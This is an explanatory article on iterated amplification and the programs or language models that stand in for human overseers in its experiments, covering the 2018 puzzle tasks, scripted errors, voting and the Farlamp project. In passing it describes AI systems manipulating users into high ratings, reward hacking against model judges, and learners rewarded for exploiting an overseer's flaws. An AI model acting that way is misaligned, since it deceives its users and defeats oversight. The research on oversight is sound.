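# Programs and language models in place of human overseers in amplification experiments

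## What does the human do in iterated amplification, and why is the human replaced?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method of training AI systems for tasks that no person could do, or even judge, unaided. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI system answer those, the person combines the answers, and the system learns to give the combined answer by itself. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) set out the method and reported the first experiments with it, done at the AI company OpenAI. In those experiments, a short program did all of the human's work. Most researchers since then have also used a substitute, often a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). How well their results apply to amplification with real people depends on what the people were supposed to do.

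Training a system requires a way to score what it does. A computer can score a game of Go, and people can label pictures, but Christiano and colleagues wanted to reach tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. A person can't take in enough information to judge these tasks well, and the real outcomes arrive years too late to learn from. Developers usually use a proxy instead, and a system trained hard enough on a proxy can go badly wrong. For instance, if user satisfaction is the proxy for long-term benefit to society, a system can score well by manipulating users into giving high ratings. Amplification is meant to avoid the proxy by building the training signal for a large question out of human judgments about small ones.

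### The two repeated steps

The human is the overseer, H, and the system being trained is the learner, X. The overseer and several copies of the learner together form the amplified system, Amplify^H(X). Given a question Q, the overseer asks a subquestion Q₁, and a copy of the learner returns an answer A₁. The overseer reads A₁, asks Q₂, and continues for a fixed number of rounds, k, then gives a final answer A. The record of the session is the sequence (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). Splitting the question into subquestions is called decomposition. Amplification is the whole step, in which the overseer, helped by the copies, answers better than one copy could alone.

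In the second step, distillation, the learner trains on pairs (Q, A) until it can give in one step the answers that the amplified system needed many steps to reach. The improved learner then becomes the helper in the amplified system, and the cycle repeats.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, sort tasks into levels of difficulty T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. If the learner can answer anything in Tₙ₋₁ directly, it can handle Tₙ by decomposition. After distillation it can answer Tₙ directly too, so the next round reaches Tₙ₊₁. Distillation limits the number of calls to the learner. If every question splits into k subquestions, working down through n levels takes about kⁿ calls at the bottom. With five subquestions and six levels, that is 15,625 calls, whereas the distilled learner needs one. Evans and colleagues acknowledge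 that this can fail, since no general method compresses an exponentially large tree of reasoning into a single call. They also call it a strong assumption that people can decompose every task at one level into tasks at the level below.

At the start the learner answers at random, so the overseer is effectively working alone and can answer only easy questions. The learner learns to answer these, and its help then lets the overseer answer slightly harder ones, and so on. This help need not be efficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies of the learner together do only 10% better than one, the amplified system still gives the learner something to improve towards.

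This training approximates an ideal called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question with the help of simulated copies of that same person, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that training would reach this ideal only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited time.

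### The jobs the human holds

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a city comparing two designs for a public transit system. An AI system trained to imitate human judgments of such designs would copy their errors. One that learned from how transit systems turn out would need ten years to get each new data point. In amplification, a person directs the comparison and copies of the learner do most of the work.

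The human overseer has to choose the subquestions. To compare two designs for a transit system, the overseer might ask which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The overseer can then split usefulness into which riders each design serves badly, how much traffic it can carry at bottlenecks, and how often it will break down, and split cost into construction, maintenance, and disruption to the city during the work. If the overseer never asks about maintenance, the final answer will leave it out, however good the learner is.

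The overseer has to judge the answers that come back. A ridership forecast may be sound or nonsense, and early in training it is often nonsense. The overseer decides whether to rely on it, ask again in a different way, or set it aside. The overseer then has to combine the answers, such as a forecast, a cost estimate and a list of risks, into one verdict.

Combining the subanswers involves many value judgments. Someone has to decide how to weigh a faster commute against a torn-up neighbourhood, which risks are acceptable, and how to trade costs now against costs in thirty years. No outside measure settles these questions. Christiano and colleagues write that the standard for a good answer is only implicit in how the human combines the subanswers, and they hope the learner will absorb it as it becomes competent. They give this as the reason a human must be involved at all.

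The overseer also notices problems, such as two subanswers about construction costs that contradict each other, or a series of subanswers that seem to favour one design. The 2018 program did a very small part of this job by returning a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Hubinger describes a much larger role, in which a human with access to the model inspects the learner for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour each time the training target changes.

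Ajeya Cotra's 2018 explainer, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares the method with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that also trains on an improved version of its own decisions. AlphaGo Zero uses a fixed search algorithm to improve them. In iterated amplification, Cotra writes, the improvement comes from an interactive process directed by human decisions. Replacing the human with a hand-coded overseer makes that process a fixed algorithm, as in AlphaGo Zero.

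In three related set-ups, the overseer does only some of these jobs, chiefly the judging. Much of the evidence about substitutes comes from these set-ups. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. In consultancy, the usual baseline for debate, a single AI system argues for an answer the experimenters assigned to it while the judge questions it. In sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are at some task, and experts score the result.

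### Why experimenters replace the human

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, explains in one sentence that using an actual human for the training signal "introduces complications", so the team had not done it yet but planned to. It does not list the complications, but they are not hard to infer.

The most obvious reason to replace the human is the time the work takes. Even the toy problems of 2018 each required between 6,000 and 24,000 consultations of the overseer, H. At a minute each, the largest would have taken one person 400 hours, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more consultations. Their original method had already reduced the number by training a human predictor, H', to imitate H's recorded decisions and generate the learner's training data in H's place. H still supplied new decisions for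 H' to imitate as the learner changed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) raises a similar problem for evaluation in general, arguing that expert ratings are expensive and hard to scale, while a model's are quick and cheap. Kim would still use the model's ratings to supplement human ones, not replace them.

Speed matters as much, because an overseer inside a training loop has to answer constantly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from language models. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system that helps non-experts specify software. They created a simulated user to scale up their experiments, and hired only one real non-expert, for ten cases, citing limited resources.

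A substitute also makes an experiment easier to repeat. A program gives the same output for the same input, so a researcher can change one thing, run the experiment again and know what made the difference. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, and kept the judge frozen throughout. If its verdicts became less accurate, the cause had to be the learner's output. A human judge's verdicts could also have changed because the judge got tired or learned to spot the learner's tricks.

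Language models are less repeatable than this suggests. According to *Relative Bias* (2025), their verdicts as judges vary randomly from one run to the next and change with the paraphrasing, formatting or order of the material. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts on each attempt, which reduces the random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias toward one style of writing.

An experimenter needs to know the correct answers to tell whether an overseer misled the learner. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason. When they trained with the model judge alone, with or without debate, they used the reference answers only for scoring. They did train on those answers in a separate comparison, to see how well the learner could do with a perfect judge, and in a side experiment on writing critiques. The 2018 tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network,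 had answers that a computer could check. Both groups acknowledge that using such tasks is a compromise. Amplification is unnecessary where an answer key exists, because one could train on the key directly. Finding a shortest path also involves no value judgments, so the choice of task removes one of the overseer's main jobs, whatever replaces the human.

OpenAI also considered tasks beyond human scale too hard for a prototype, and small tasks with clear rules are the ones for which someone can write the overseer as a program. For a proposed project on high-school mathematics, Evans and colleagues similarly advised starting with decompositions from an algorithm and bringing people in later. One reason was that the way people usually solve problems is unlikely to produce the most useful decompositions, so researchers would first have to work out which kinds help and then train people to write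 them.

Progress toward the later stage has been slow. In October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. A year later, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) called it an open question which tasks can be usefully decomposed.

Researchers sometimes replace the human for reasons other than convenience. Kenton and colleagues used a weaker model as judge partly because they expect developers to use last year's model to supervise the training of this year's. The overseer in that arrangement is a model, so their results bear on it directly, but applying them to human overseers requires a further argument.

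### The kinds of substitute

The experiments use five kinds of substitute for the human. They differ in how much of the human's work they do and in what makes an answer count as correct.

| Substitute | Which of the human's jobs it holds | Where the notion of a correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded program (Christiano and colleagues) | Chooses subquestions and combines subanswers; flags subanswers that conflict | The programmers' rule, which they know to be correct for the task |
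| Program with injected mistakes | The same jobs, with errors at points the experimenter picks | The error-free rule, or an answer key |
| Learned imitator, such as the human predictor H' | Chooses subquestions and combines subanswers by copying recorded decisions | Whatever the imitated overseer decided, mistakes included |
| Weaker language model (Kenton and colleagues) | Judges a finished solution; in other designs, also decomposes and combines | The model's own assessment; the experimenters hold an answer key for scoring |
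| Language model told to act as a person (Zhou and colleagues; Carro and colleagues) | States a user's preferences (Zhou), or judges a debate from an assigned starting belief (Carro) | A hidden document of requirements (Zhou), or pairs of statements, one true and one false, fixed in advance (Carro) |

Of the experiments in the table, only the one by Zhou and colleagues has the substitute do something like supplying values. Their system breaks a short request, say for a recipe-sharing site, into a tree of small design decisions. At each one, the simulated user picks or ranks options, or replies that it doesn't know or doesn't care. Its preferences come from a requirements document that a language model wrote beforehand from a real website, and the score is the share of the document's individual requirements that the finished specification meets. Because the simulated user has the finished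 document in its instructions, it has little occasion to change its mind halfway through or to discover a preference only on seeing the options, as a real client might.

These experiments depart most from the original idea in the right-hand column. The transit comparison has no answer key, and the right verdict is roughly whatever a careful person would decide with enough good help. Formal work on debate often takes a similar view. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that such work treats human judgments as defining what is correct and looks for protocols that need only a few of them. The paper itself treats the person as a checker who can make mistakes, so it needs two error rates, one for how often a check lets a false claim through and one for how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Experiments that use substitutes for the human mostly fit this model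 of a fallible checker. A researcher with an answer key can count an overseer's mistakes precisely, but only on questions where the overseer's judgment doesn't define the correct answer.

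## What can a hand-coded overseer establish?

When Christiano and colleagues used a short program as the overseer, their learner nearly matched a model trained directly on the correct answers. Repeated rounds of amplification and distillation can therefore work when every decomposition is correct. The result does not show whether people could supply such decompositions for the tasks amplification is meant for.

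### The five tasks

The experiments used five puzzles from computer science. In each one, the learner receives a set of facts, called the context, and answers questions about it. For example, the context might be a network of 64 points with 128 one-way links, and a question might be how many steps it takes to get from one point to another.

The overseer never sees the whole context. It can ask primitive questions, each about a single fact, such as whether a link runs from one point to another, and it immediately receives the correct answer. All other questions go to the learner. This setup imitates a person who can look up individual lines in a document too long to read in full.

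| Task | What the learner has to answer | How the program splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k rounds of a fixed shuffle? | Go half the rounds, then half again, then one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given a list of definitions that refer to one another? | Look up the definition of x, evaluate the two variables in it, look up the result of combining them | 6,000 |
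| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains point x? | Find a point on the way from x to the labelled point, then ask for the label from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings matching a pattern such as `0**1**` add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

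Permutation powering is the easiest to follow by hand. A permutation σ sends each element of a set to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same place. σᵏ(x) is where x ends up after σ is applied k times. The program halves the power, using σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) for even powers and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))) for odd ones. Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))).

In one shuffle of eight elements, 1 goes to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 back to 1, while 6, 7 and 8 form a separate loop. To find σ¹³(1), the program sends the learner the question "What is σ⁶(1)?" Six steps around a loop of five end one place further on, so the right reply is 2. The program then sends "What is σ⁶(2)?", where the right reply is 3. Finally it asks the primitive question "What is σ(3)?", gets 4, and returns it as the answer. In the form (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, A), the transcript is (σ¹³(1)?, σ⁶(1)?, 2,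 σ⁶(2)?, 3, σ(3)?, 4, 4).

The program goes down only one level, so the learner has to answer the σ⁶ questions in a single step. If the program went all the way down, it would split each σ⁶ question into two σ³ questions and each σ³ question into three lookups. With the last step added, that makes 13 lookups, the same number as following the shuffle round by round. Christiano and colleagues note that running the decompositions directly would be inefficient for all five tasks. The decomposition saves work once the learner can answer the lower-level questions in one step.

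A wrong subanswer can lead to a wrong final answer without being detected. If the learner wrongly answers 7 to "What is σ⁶(1)?", the program next queries σ⁶(7), which is 7, and then σ(7), which is 8, and returns 8. The rule for this task includes no test that would catch the mistake, because 7 is a valid element of the set.

### How the training ran

Four processes ran in parallel.

1. The program answered sampled questions with the learner's help, and the researchers' system stored a transcript of every session.
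2. The human predictor H′ trained on these transcripts until it could produce the program's next subquestion or its final answer.
3. H′ then took the program's place on many more questions, again with the learner's help, and produced pairs (Q, A).
4. The learner trained on those pairs.

Only process 1 used the overseer, and it ran throughout because the learner kept changing.

Process 4 needed the predictor because no person could have produced enough training targets. A run lasted between 100,000 and 200,000 batches, and by the end each batch held 3,200 or 6,400 questions (64 or 128 about each of 50 contexts). The learner processed each context once and reused the work for every question about it, which made training about ten times faster.

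In permutation powering, squares and cubes need only primitive questions, so the amplified system can answer them while the learner is still guessing at random. Once the learner can answer them too, its help lets the amplified system answer powers from 4 to 7, then from 8 to 15, and so on up to 63, for five levels in all. Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy at each level. The learner was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating at that level. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than the learner had been one level down, because it needed several correct subanswers at once.

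Small losses of this kind could add up. Suppose the learner is always one percentage point less accurate than the amplified system and its errors are independent. It then gets 99% of squares and cubes right. One level up, the amplified system needs two correct subanswers, so it is right 98% of the time and the learner 97%. By the fifth level, the learner's accuracy has fallen to 72%. Losses in the actual runs were presumably smaller, since the learner came close to the supervised baseline, but this arithmetic shows that a correct overseer did not guarantee success.

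The researchers also controlled the size of the problems. Training began with contexts of size 8, and the size increased whenever the learner reached 85% accuracy, to a maximum of 64. Half the training contexts were at the current size and the rest were mostly smaller. Accuracy here meant agreement with the amplified system's answers, which might have been wrong. Apart from the single facts that primitive questions returned, the researchers used the true answers only to score the results and train the comparison model. Supervised learning on the true answers also needed a curriculum to learn these tasks in reasonable time, so the curriculum gave amplification no special advantage.

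The team also had the amplified system use a running average of the learner's recent versions instead of the latest one, because early trials suggested that this made training more stable.

### How amplification compared with learning from the true answers

On all five tasks, the learner trained by amplification ended up performing close to the one trained on correct answers. It needed somewhat more training steps, and about twice as much computation per question because each target took between 3 and 10 calls to both the learner and H′ to produce. A third of the test problems were of size 8, a third were of size 64 and the rest were in between. This mix might have made the result look better than it was, but Christiano and colleagues report that the curves look essentially the same on the hardest problems reached so far.

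OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the work that these tasks have direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know", and that the goal was to match supervised learning while using less information. A learner could not meaningfully do better than the true answers on these tasks.

Supervised learning took tens of millions of labelled examples. Even ten million is more than 400 times the number of calls made to the program on shortest path, the most demanding task.

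In permutation powering, H′ has a much easier job than the learner. The exponent is in binary, so 13 is 1101 and 6 is 110. To split the question, H′ only has to delete the last digit, copy the learner's reply into the next question, and add a lookup if the deleted digit was a 1. H′ was also designed with a mechanism for copying symbols from earlier steps. The learner must work out in one pass where an element lands after as many as 63 applications of a permutation it has never seen.

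Christiano and colleagues expect the same to hold for realistic tasks, because decomposing a task is strictly easier than solving it without the learner's help. That seems right about the effort the overseer needs to make, but less clearly right about how hard the overseer is to imitate. Someone deciding which subquestions to ask about a transit system may draw on everything they know about cities, and a model of that person would have to capture much of that knowledge. Christiano and colleagues allow for this, noting that modelling H might require a high-quality language model.

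The tasks with the most complicated scripts also needed the most calls. Union find needed 20,000 and shortest path 24,000, while none of the others needed more than 10,000. Five tasks are too few to establish a trend. Still, if it takes 24,000 calls to imitate a script of about a dozen lines, a small network trained from scratch would probably need far more to imitate a person. A pretrained language model would start from a much better position, so the 2018 counts are a poor guide to how many calls it would need.

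### The shortest-path script

The shortest-path script splits questions and also has to handle frequent wrong answers from the learner, so it comes closer than any other overseer in these experiments to exercising judgment.

Consider a small network with links from x to a, from x to b, from a to y, from b to c, and from c to y. The shortest route from x to y goes through a and takes two steps, while the route through b takes three.

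To find the distance from x to y, the script first uses a primitive question to check whether x links directly to y. If it does, the script returns 1. Otherwise, the script gets the learner's answer for z, the first point on the path from x to y, and checks whether x links to z. If it doesn't, the script returns "?". If it does, the script gets the learner's answer for d, the distance from z to y, and returns d + 1.

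In the example, suppose the learner names c as the first point. No link runs from x to c, so the script returns "?". If the learner names b, the check passes because the link exists. The learner then correctly gives 2 as the distance from b to y, and the script returns 3, which is wrong. The check catches only impossible answers, so a bad choice such as b passes. It also doesn't test d, so a wrong distance goes directly into the result.

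The script handles the other kind of question, "What is the first point on the path from x to y?", by comparing candidates. It begins by putting the same question to the learner, which gives one candidate. A second candidate comes, at random, either from asking the learner again or from picking a random neighbour of x. Primitive questions then establish which of the candidates x actually links to. If it links to neither, the script returns a random neighbour of x, and if it links to only one, the script returns that one. If it links to both, the script gets from the learner the distance from each candidate to the destination and returns the closer. (As printed, the script measures these distances from one of the candidates instead of the destination, which looks like a slip.)

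This comparison can repair the error that the distance check missed. Suppose the learner proposes b and the random neighbour is a, both real neighbours of x. The learner gives b's distance to y as 2 and a's as 1, so the script returns a, and the learner trains on a as the right answer. The learner is then more likely to name a next time, which gives the correct distance of 2 from x to y.

The repair depends on the learner's distances being right for the shorter stretch. In the example they soon would be, because the script can confirm by itself that a links directly to y. The learner's distances for longer paths build on those for shorter ones in the same way. Random guessing also helps, because points in these networks average only two outgoing links, so a random neighbour is often the right one.

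The textbook method is simpler. In Evans and colleagues' version, it finds the shortest distance from s to t by taking every point x that links to t, adding the distance from s to x to the length of the last step from x to t, and choosing the smallest total. That requires a list of all the points that link to t, but the 2018 overseer could get only one random neighbour at a time. Its designers therefore had to devise a way to search with partial information and unreliable help. They understood shortest paths thoroughly and could predict which mistakes the learner was likely to make.

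### What the program supplied

According to OpenAI's announcement, the method assumes that a person can break a task into clear smaller parts and that they can do very small instances of it. In its example, a person might split the task of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. A very small instance would be deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious. Both assumptions were true by construction in the experiments.

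In wildcard search, for instance, every string begins with either 0 or 1, so the total is exactly the sum of the two parts. Wildcard search has no counterpart to the question of how attacks on servers and routers might interact. In a real security review, that question could be the hardest of the three, and a person might not think to ask it.

The answers to primitive questions were also always correct. A person judging a line in a log file can be wrong, and the learner's earliest training then includes that error. In the shortest-path script, every check on the learner also depends on the primitive answers, so it matters that the script's test of a link is never wrong.

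The program also split the same question by the same rule every time, apart from the random choices in the script, so H′ had one fixed rule to learn. Two people would probably split a question about transit costs differently, and one person might split it differently a week later. H′ would then have to learn a range of acceptable splits, some better than others.

The program handled bad subanswers sensibly by returning "?", falling back on a random neighbour, or comparing two candidates. Confident-looking answers had no more effect on it than hesitant ones. The researchers also left "?" out of the 85% accuracy measure because it is easy to predict, and a learner could otherwise have moved on to larger problems by returning it at the right times.

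The experimenters also helped the learner by choosing which questions to train on. The learner can only help with a subquestion if it has practised similar ones, so the training questions have to include every kind of subquestion the overseer might ask. In permutation powering, the experimenters gave each of the five levels an equal share of the training questions. If they had picked powers at random between 2 and 63, squares and cubes would have made up about 3% of the questions, and powers of 32 or more over half. The learner would then have had little practice on the easy questions, which all the others depend on.

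The programmers could easily arrange equal shares because they knew which subquestions would come up. Christiano and colleagues point out that in realistic use, a designer would start with the questions people care about and then have to build a training set that also covers the subquestions the overseer might ask. For example, someone training a system to compare transit designs would need to foresee questions about bond interest rates and train door failure rates.

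In all five tasks, a question splits mostly into smaller questions of the same few kinds. Evans and colleagues observe that this let the 2018 team train a separate model for each task, and propose training a single model on many types of decomposition. The transit comparison would require something like that, since its subquestions range from traffic forecasts to the social effects of construction.

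### What the result supports

The experiments support the claim that a learner can improve by training on targets it helps to produce, with no external reward, and that this process can be stable. Wrong subanswers produce wrong targets, and a learner trained on wrong targets gives more wrong subanswers. The system could therefore have settled on confident but wrong answers. It didn't in these tasks, probably largely because the primitive questions kept the bottom level correct, and each level could then correct the one above.

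They also provide strong evidence that, for these five tasks, a decomposition can be much easier to learn than the task it solves.

Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications in their experiments. First, they replaced the human with an algorithm, and write that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a model could learn messy real-world decompositions. Second, they chose tasks whose answers a computer can work out. Third, they started with a set of questions that already covered the subquestions. Fourth, they trained the learner to imitate the amplified system's answers, though they suspect that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and training the learner to maximise it.

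A learner that imitates a flawed overseer copies the flaws at roughly the rate at which they occur, whereas a learner that maximises a reward has an incentive to find the flaws and produce more of whatever triggers them. When the overseer is a correct program, there is much less to find, so the 2018 result provides little evidence about the stability of a system that combines reward maximisation with a fallible overseer.

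The experiments also show only that the learner's answers were right. The learner never trains on the intermediate steps, so it may reach its answers by a quite different route from the overseer's. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving a problem as a whole can be far more efficient than solving it in pieces. But a careful decomposition therefore gives no assurance that the trained model reasons carefully.

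### Is it sound to leave the human out?

Researchers have good reason to test the learning machinery by itself. If a full experiment with human overseers failed, they would have trouble telling whether the people had chosen poor subquestions or the learner had failed to absorb good ones. Using a correct program as the overseer rules out poor subquestions as the cause.

The learner can fail even when the overseer is perfect. Evans and colleagues give the example of multiplying large numbers, where the decomposition is simple and always correct (8 × 17 is 8 × 10 plus 8 × 7). Yet a small, simple neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even from millions of correct examples, and training it on its own answers generally makes the task harder. Failure in the 2018 experiments would therefore have been a reason to expect any version with human overseers to fail too, so their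 success removed one reason for doubt.

Christiano described research on the problem in similar terms in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). He divided the open problems into conceptual questions about which approach could scale to very powerful systems, factual questions about human reasoning, and the practical problem of making machine learning work with both. He said the human questions and the machine learning questions call for different experiments and mostly different people. On this view, the 2018 paper reports a machine learning experiment, and its lack of evidence about people is not a flaw.

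Irving and Askell proposed the opposite substitution in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They would keep the human overseer and have other people play the AI systems, so the experiment would involve no machine learning. This is a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction, in which a hidden person plays the machine. In their version, everyone would know that people had replaced the machines. One advantage is that the results don't depend on the limitations of the AI systems available at the time. Irving and Askell argue that only experiments with people can resolve uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias, and improving a hand-coded overseer would not replace those experiments.

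The objection is that the hand-coded experiments removed the part that was most in doubt. The 2018 paper's stated key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of the learner so that together they do better than one. The paper supports this by analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals. It adds that copies of a learner should be easier to organise than people, because they can work one after another and have no office politics or conflicting incentives. The analogy is reasonable but incomplete, because organisations also rely on long acquaintance with a problem and a lot of informal conversation, and an overseer who passes short questions to separate copies has neither. In the 2019 interview, Christiano still listed whether people can split questions into even slightly easier ones as something to find out.

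In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra wanted researchers to work on "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving health advice, for which no simple program can generate an adequate training signal. She considered Go a poor test because the win-or-lose signal is enough to bring out everything a system can do. The five tasks of 2018 have the same drawback, although the researchers withheld the signal from the learner. More broadly, Cotra argued that researchers should practise what they eventually need to be good at. One commenter replied that toy models of the relevant phenomena are popular and useful in machine learning, and that she had given little reason to think larger-scale work more valuable.

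I think both sides are right about different claims, and the defence holds for the narrower one. A correct program is a good way to test whether bootstrapping can be stable, because that is a question about learning. But the learning process and the people could each pass their own tests and still fail when combined. The learner's mistakes depend on what the overseer asks, and a person would adjust their questions to the mistakes they had seen. People playing the AI systems would make human mistakes, which may be easier for an overseer to spot than a model's. Researchers can partly address this by writing deliberate mistakes into the program, which at least shows how much error the learning process tolerates.

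### Efficient algorithms, inefficient algorithms and human data

How much a hand-coded overseer can achieve also depends on the kind of program it is. Evans and colleagues distinguish two cases in their 2019 proposals for further experiments.

An efficient algorithm can solve every problem in the class with a reasonable amount of computation, as the standard methods for multiplication and shortest paths do. A neural network trained by amplification is unlikely to do better than such an algorithm, so the experiment can only be a study of the training method. All five tasks of 2018 are of this kind. Running their particular decompositions in full wastes computation, but an ordinary program that stores its intermediate results would solve any of the puzzles almost instantly.

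An inefficient algorithm is correct in principle but so slow that it can handle only small problems. A hand-coded overseer that uses such an algorithm could lead to something new, because the learner might compress the slow procedure into a fast one and go on to problems the algorithm could never finish. The game-playing system AlphaZero does something similar. Nobody can search the full tree of moves in chess or Go, and AlphaZero's network doesn't play perfectly, but it condenses enough of the search to play impressively by human standards. In competitive matches, AlphaZero also searches ahead from the current position, which makes it play better than the network alone. Similarly, a program could search through formal proofs if mathematical problems were stated in a fully formal language. But Evans and colleagues couldn't say what even an inefficient algorithm would look like for advanced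 problems in ordinary language.

They hoped to find a middle course in high-school mathematics. A program had generated a large set of math problems by combining simpler ones, for example by hiding a number inside an equation and then asking whether it is prime. Running that program in reverse would decompose each problem. But the steps used to build a problem aren't necessarily the best ones for teaching a learner to solve it. They might be too fine or too coarse, so someone still has to find out whether a correct decomposition is useful.

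Evans and colleagues argue that human data is more general, because people can decompose questions in areas such as common-sense reasoning, where nobody knows how to write the algorithm. Those areas are also closer to the tasks amplification is meant for. They considered having people provide some decompositions and a program add more. They also wanted to know how robust the amplified system would be to noise in its training data, and whether some kinds of decomposition make it more robust to errors than others. The 2018 experiments couldn't test either question, because their overseer's rule contained no errors.

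## What happens when mistakes are written into a scripted overseer?

Researchers can write mistakes into a correct program and use it as the overseer. Two such overseers with the same rate of mistakes can have very different effects on a learner, depending on whether the mistakes recur under the same conditions.

### How errors compound, and when voting helps

Suppose a question splits in two, and each half splits again, until the tree has six levels. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 questions. If the overseer has an independent 1% chance of mishandling each question, and any single mistake spoils the final answer, the final answer is correct with probability 0.99⁶³, or about 53%.

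One remedy is to run every step three times and take the majority answer. A step then fails only if at least two of the three runs are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). With this change, the tree gives the right answer about 98% of the time.

Taking a majority vote of three runs works only because the mistakes are independent. If a step goes wrong because the overseer always gets that question wrong, all three runs give the same wrong answer and voting doesn't help. Voting can even increase the error rate. If the overseer gets some kind of question wrong 70% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 78% of the time.

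In 2016 Christiano proposed adding a step of this sort to amplification and called it reliability amplification. *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter, explains that capability amplification makes a system more capable by combining many decisions, but this also gives the system more chances to fail, so reliability amplification is needed as a complement to bring the failure rate back down.

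The example shows how low the initial error rate has to be. After voting, the tree is wrong 1.9% of the time, which is worse than the 1% error rate of a single step. If the learner copies that rate and the cycle repeats, the next tree is wrong about 6% of the time. If the single-step error rate started at 0.1%, the tree would be wrong only 0.02% of the time, and each round would improve on the last. For 63 steps and three votes, the break-even point is near 0.5%. With five votes, errors would shrink each round even from a starting rate of 1%.

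A simple vote works poorly for most real questions because they have many acceptable answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, three copies picking at random will almost never agree. In Christiano's scheme, the copies therefore discuss the decision, propose one action each and vote for every proposal they approve of. This helps only if sound copies can recognise a good proposal at better than chance.

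Voting can prevent errors even over a very long task when its conditions hold. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), language models solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The solution took over a million moves, and the system made no mistakes. Each call to a model chose one move, and the system kept sampling answers for that move until one was k votes ahead. If the right answer has probability p and a single wrong answer competes with it, the right one wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ). By this formula, at p = 99%, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without error, and requiring a lead of four gives about 99%.

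But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition in advance, and their method requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one at any step. A systematic error breaks that requirement. They also discarded answers with warning signs such as bad formatting, to reduce mistakes that recur across votes.

Most real voters fall between independent and identical. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as p(1−p)(1 + (N−1)ρ)/N, where N is the number of voters, p is the probability that each is right, and ρ is the average correlation between them. As voters are added, the variance shrinks towards p(1−p)ρ, which is zero only if the voters are uncorrelated. At ρ = 0.2, a hundred voters give about the same variance as five independent ones.

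*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote may have fallen short partly because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Using only accurate models would not eliminate shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of accurate models are more alike.

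### Farlamp: adding failures to the 2018 system

In his Farlamp project, which Christiano funded, Richard Möhn tried to find out whether amplification needs a separate reliability step. The name is short for "failures in RL-based amplification", where RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Möhn wrote in *Announcing the Farlamp project* that he wanted to know under what conditions amplification raises or lowers the failure rate.

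Möhn planned to take the code from the 2018 experiments, make the overseer fail, and measure how often the whole system failed as a result. He also planned to convert the system from imitation to reinforcement learning and study overseer failures in that version.

His first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, appeared in February 2020. "SupAmp" was his name for the 2018 system, which used supervised learning. He ran a very small version on easy tasks so that he could quickly see the effect of changes to the code. He was encouraged that the learner became more reliable than the amplified system it learned from.

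The opposite had been true in the 2018 experiments, probably because the mistakes came from a different source. With a correct overseer, errors in the training answers came from the learner and the human predictor, so they probably tended to recur. Failures added from outside have no pattern for the learner to copy if they occur at random.

Möhn wrote that such a small experiment yields few insights. His other results either confirmed his understanding of the code or were useless because of his own mistakes, which he was glad to have found before running anything more expensive. He left AI alignment research later in 2020, before the reinforcement-learning phase, so his finding doesn't show what happens when a learner is rewarded for triggering the overseer's failures.

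### Why random errors fade and systematic errors stay

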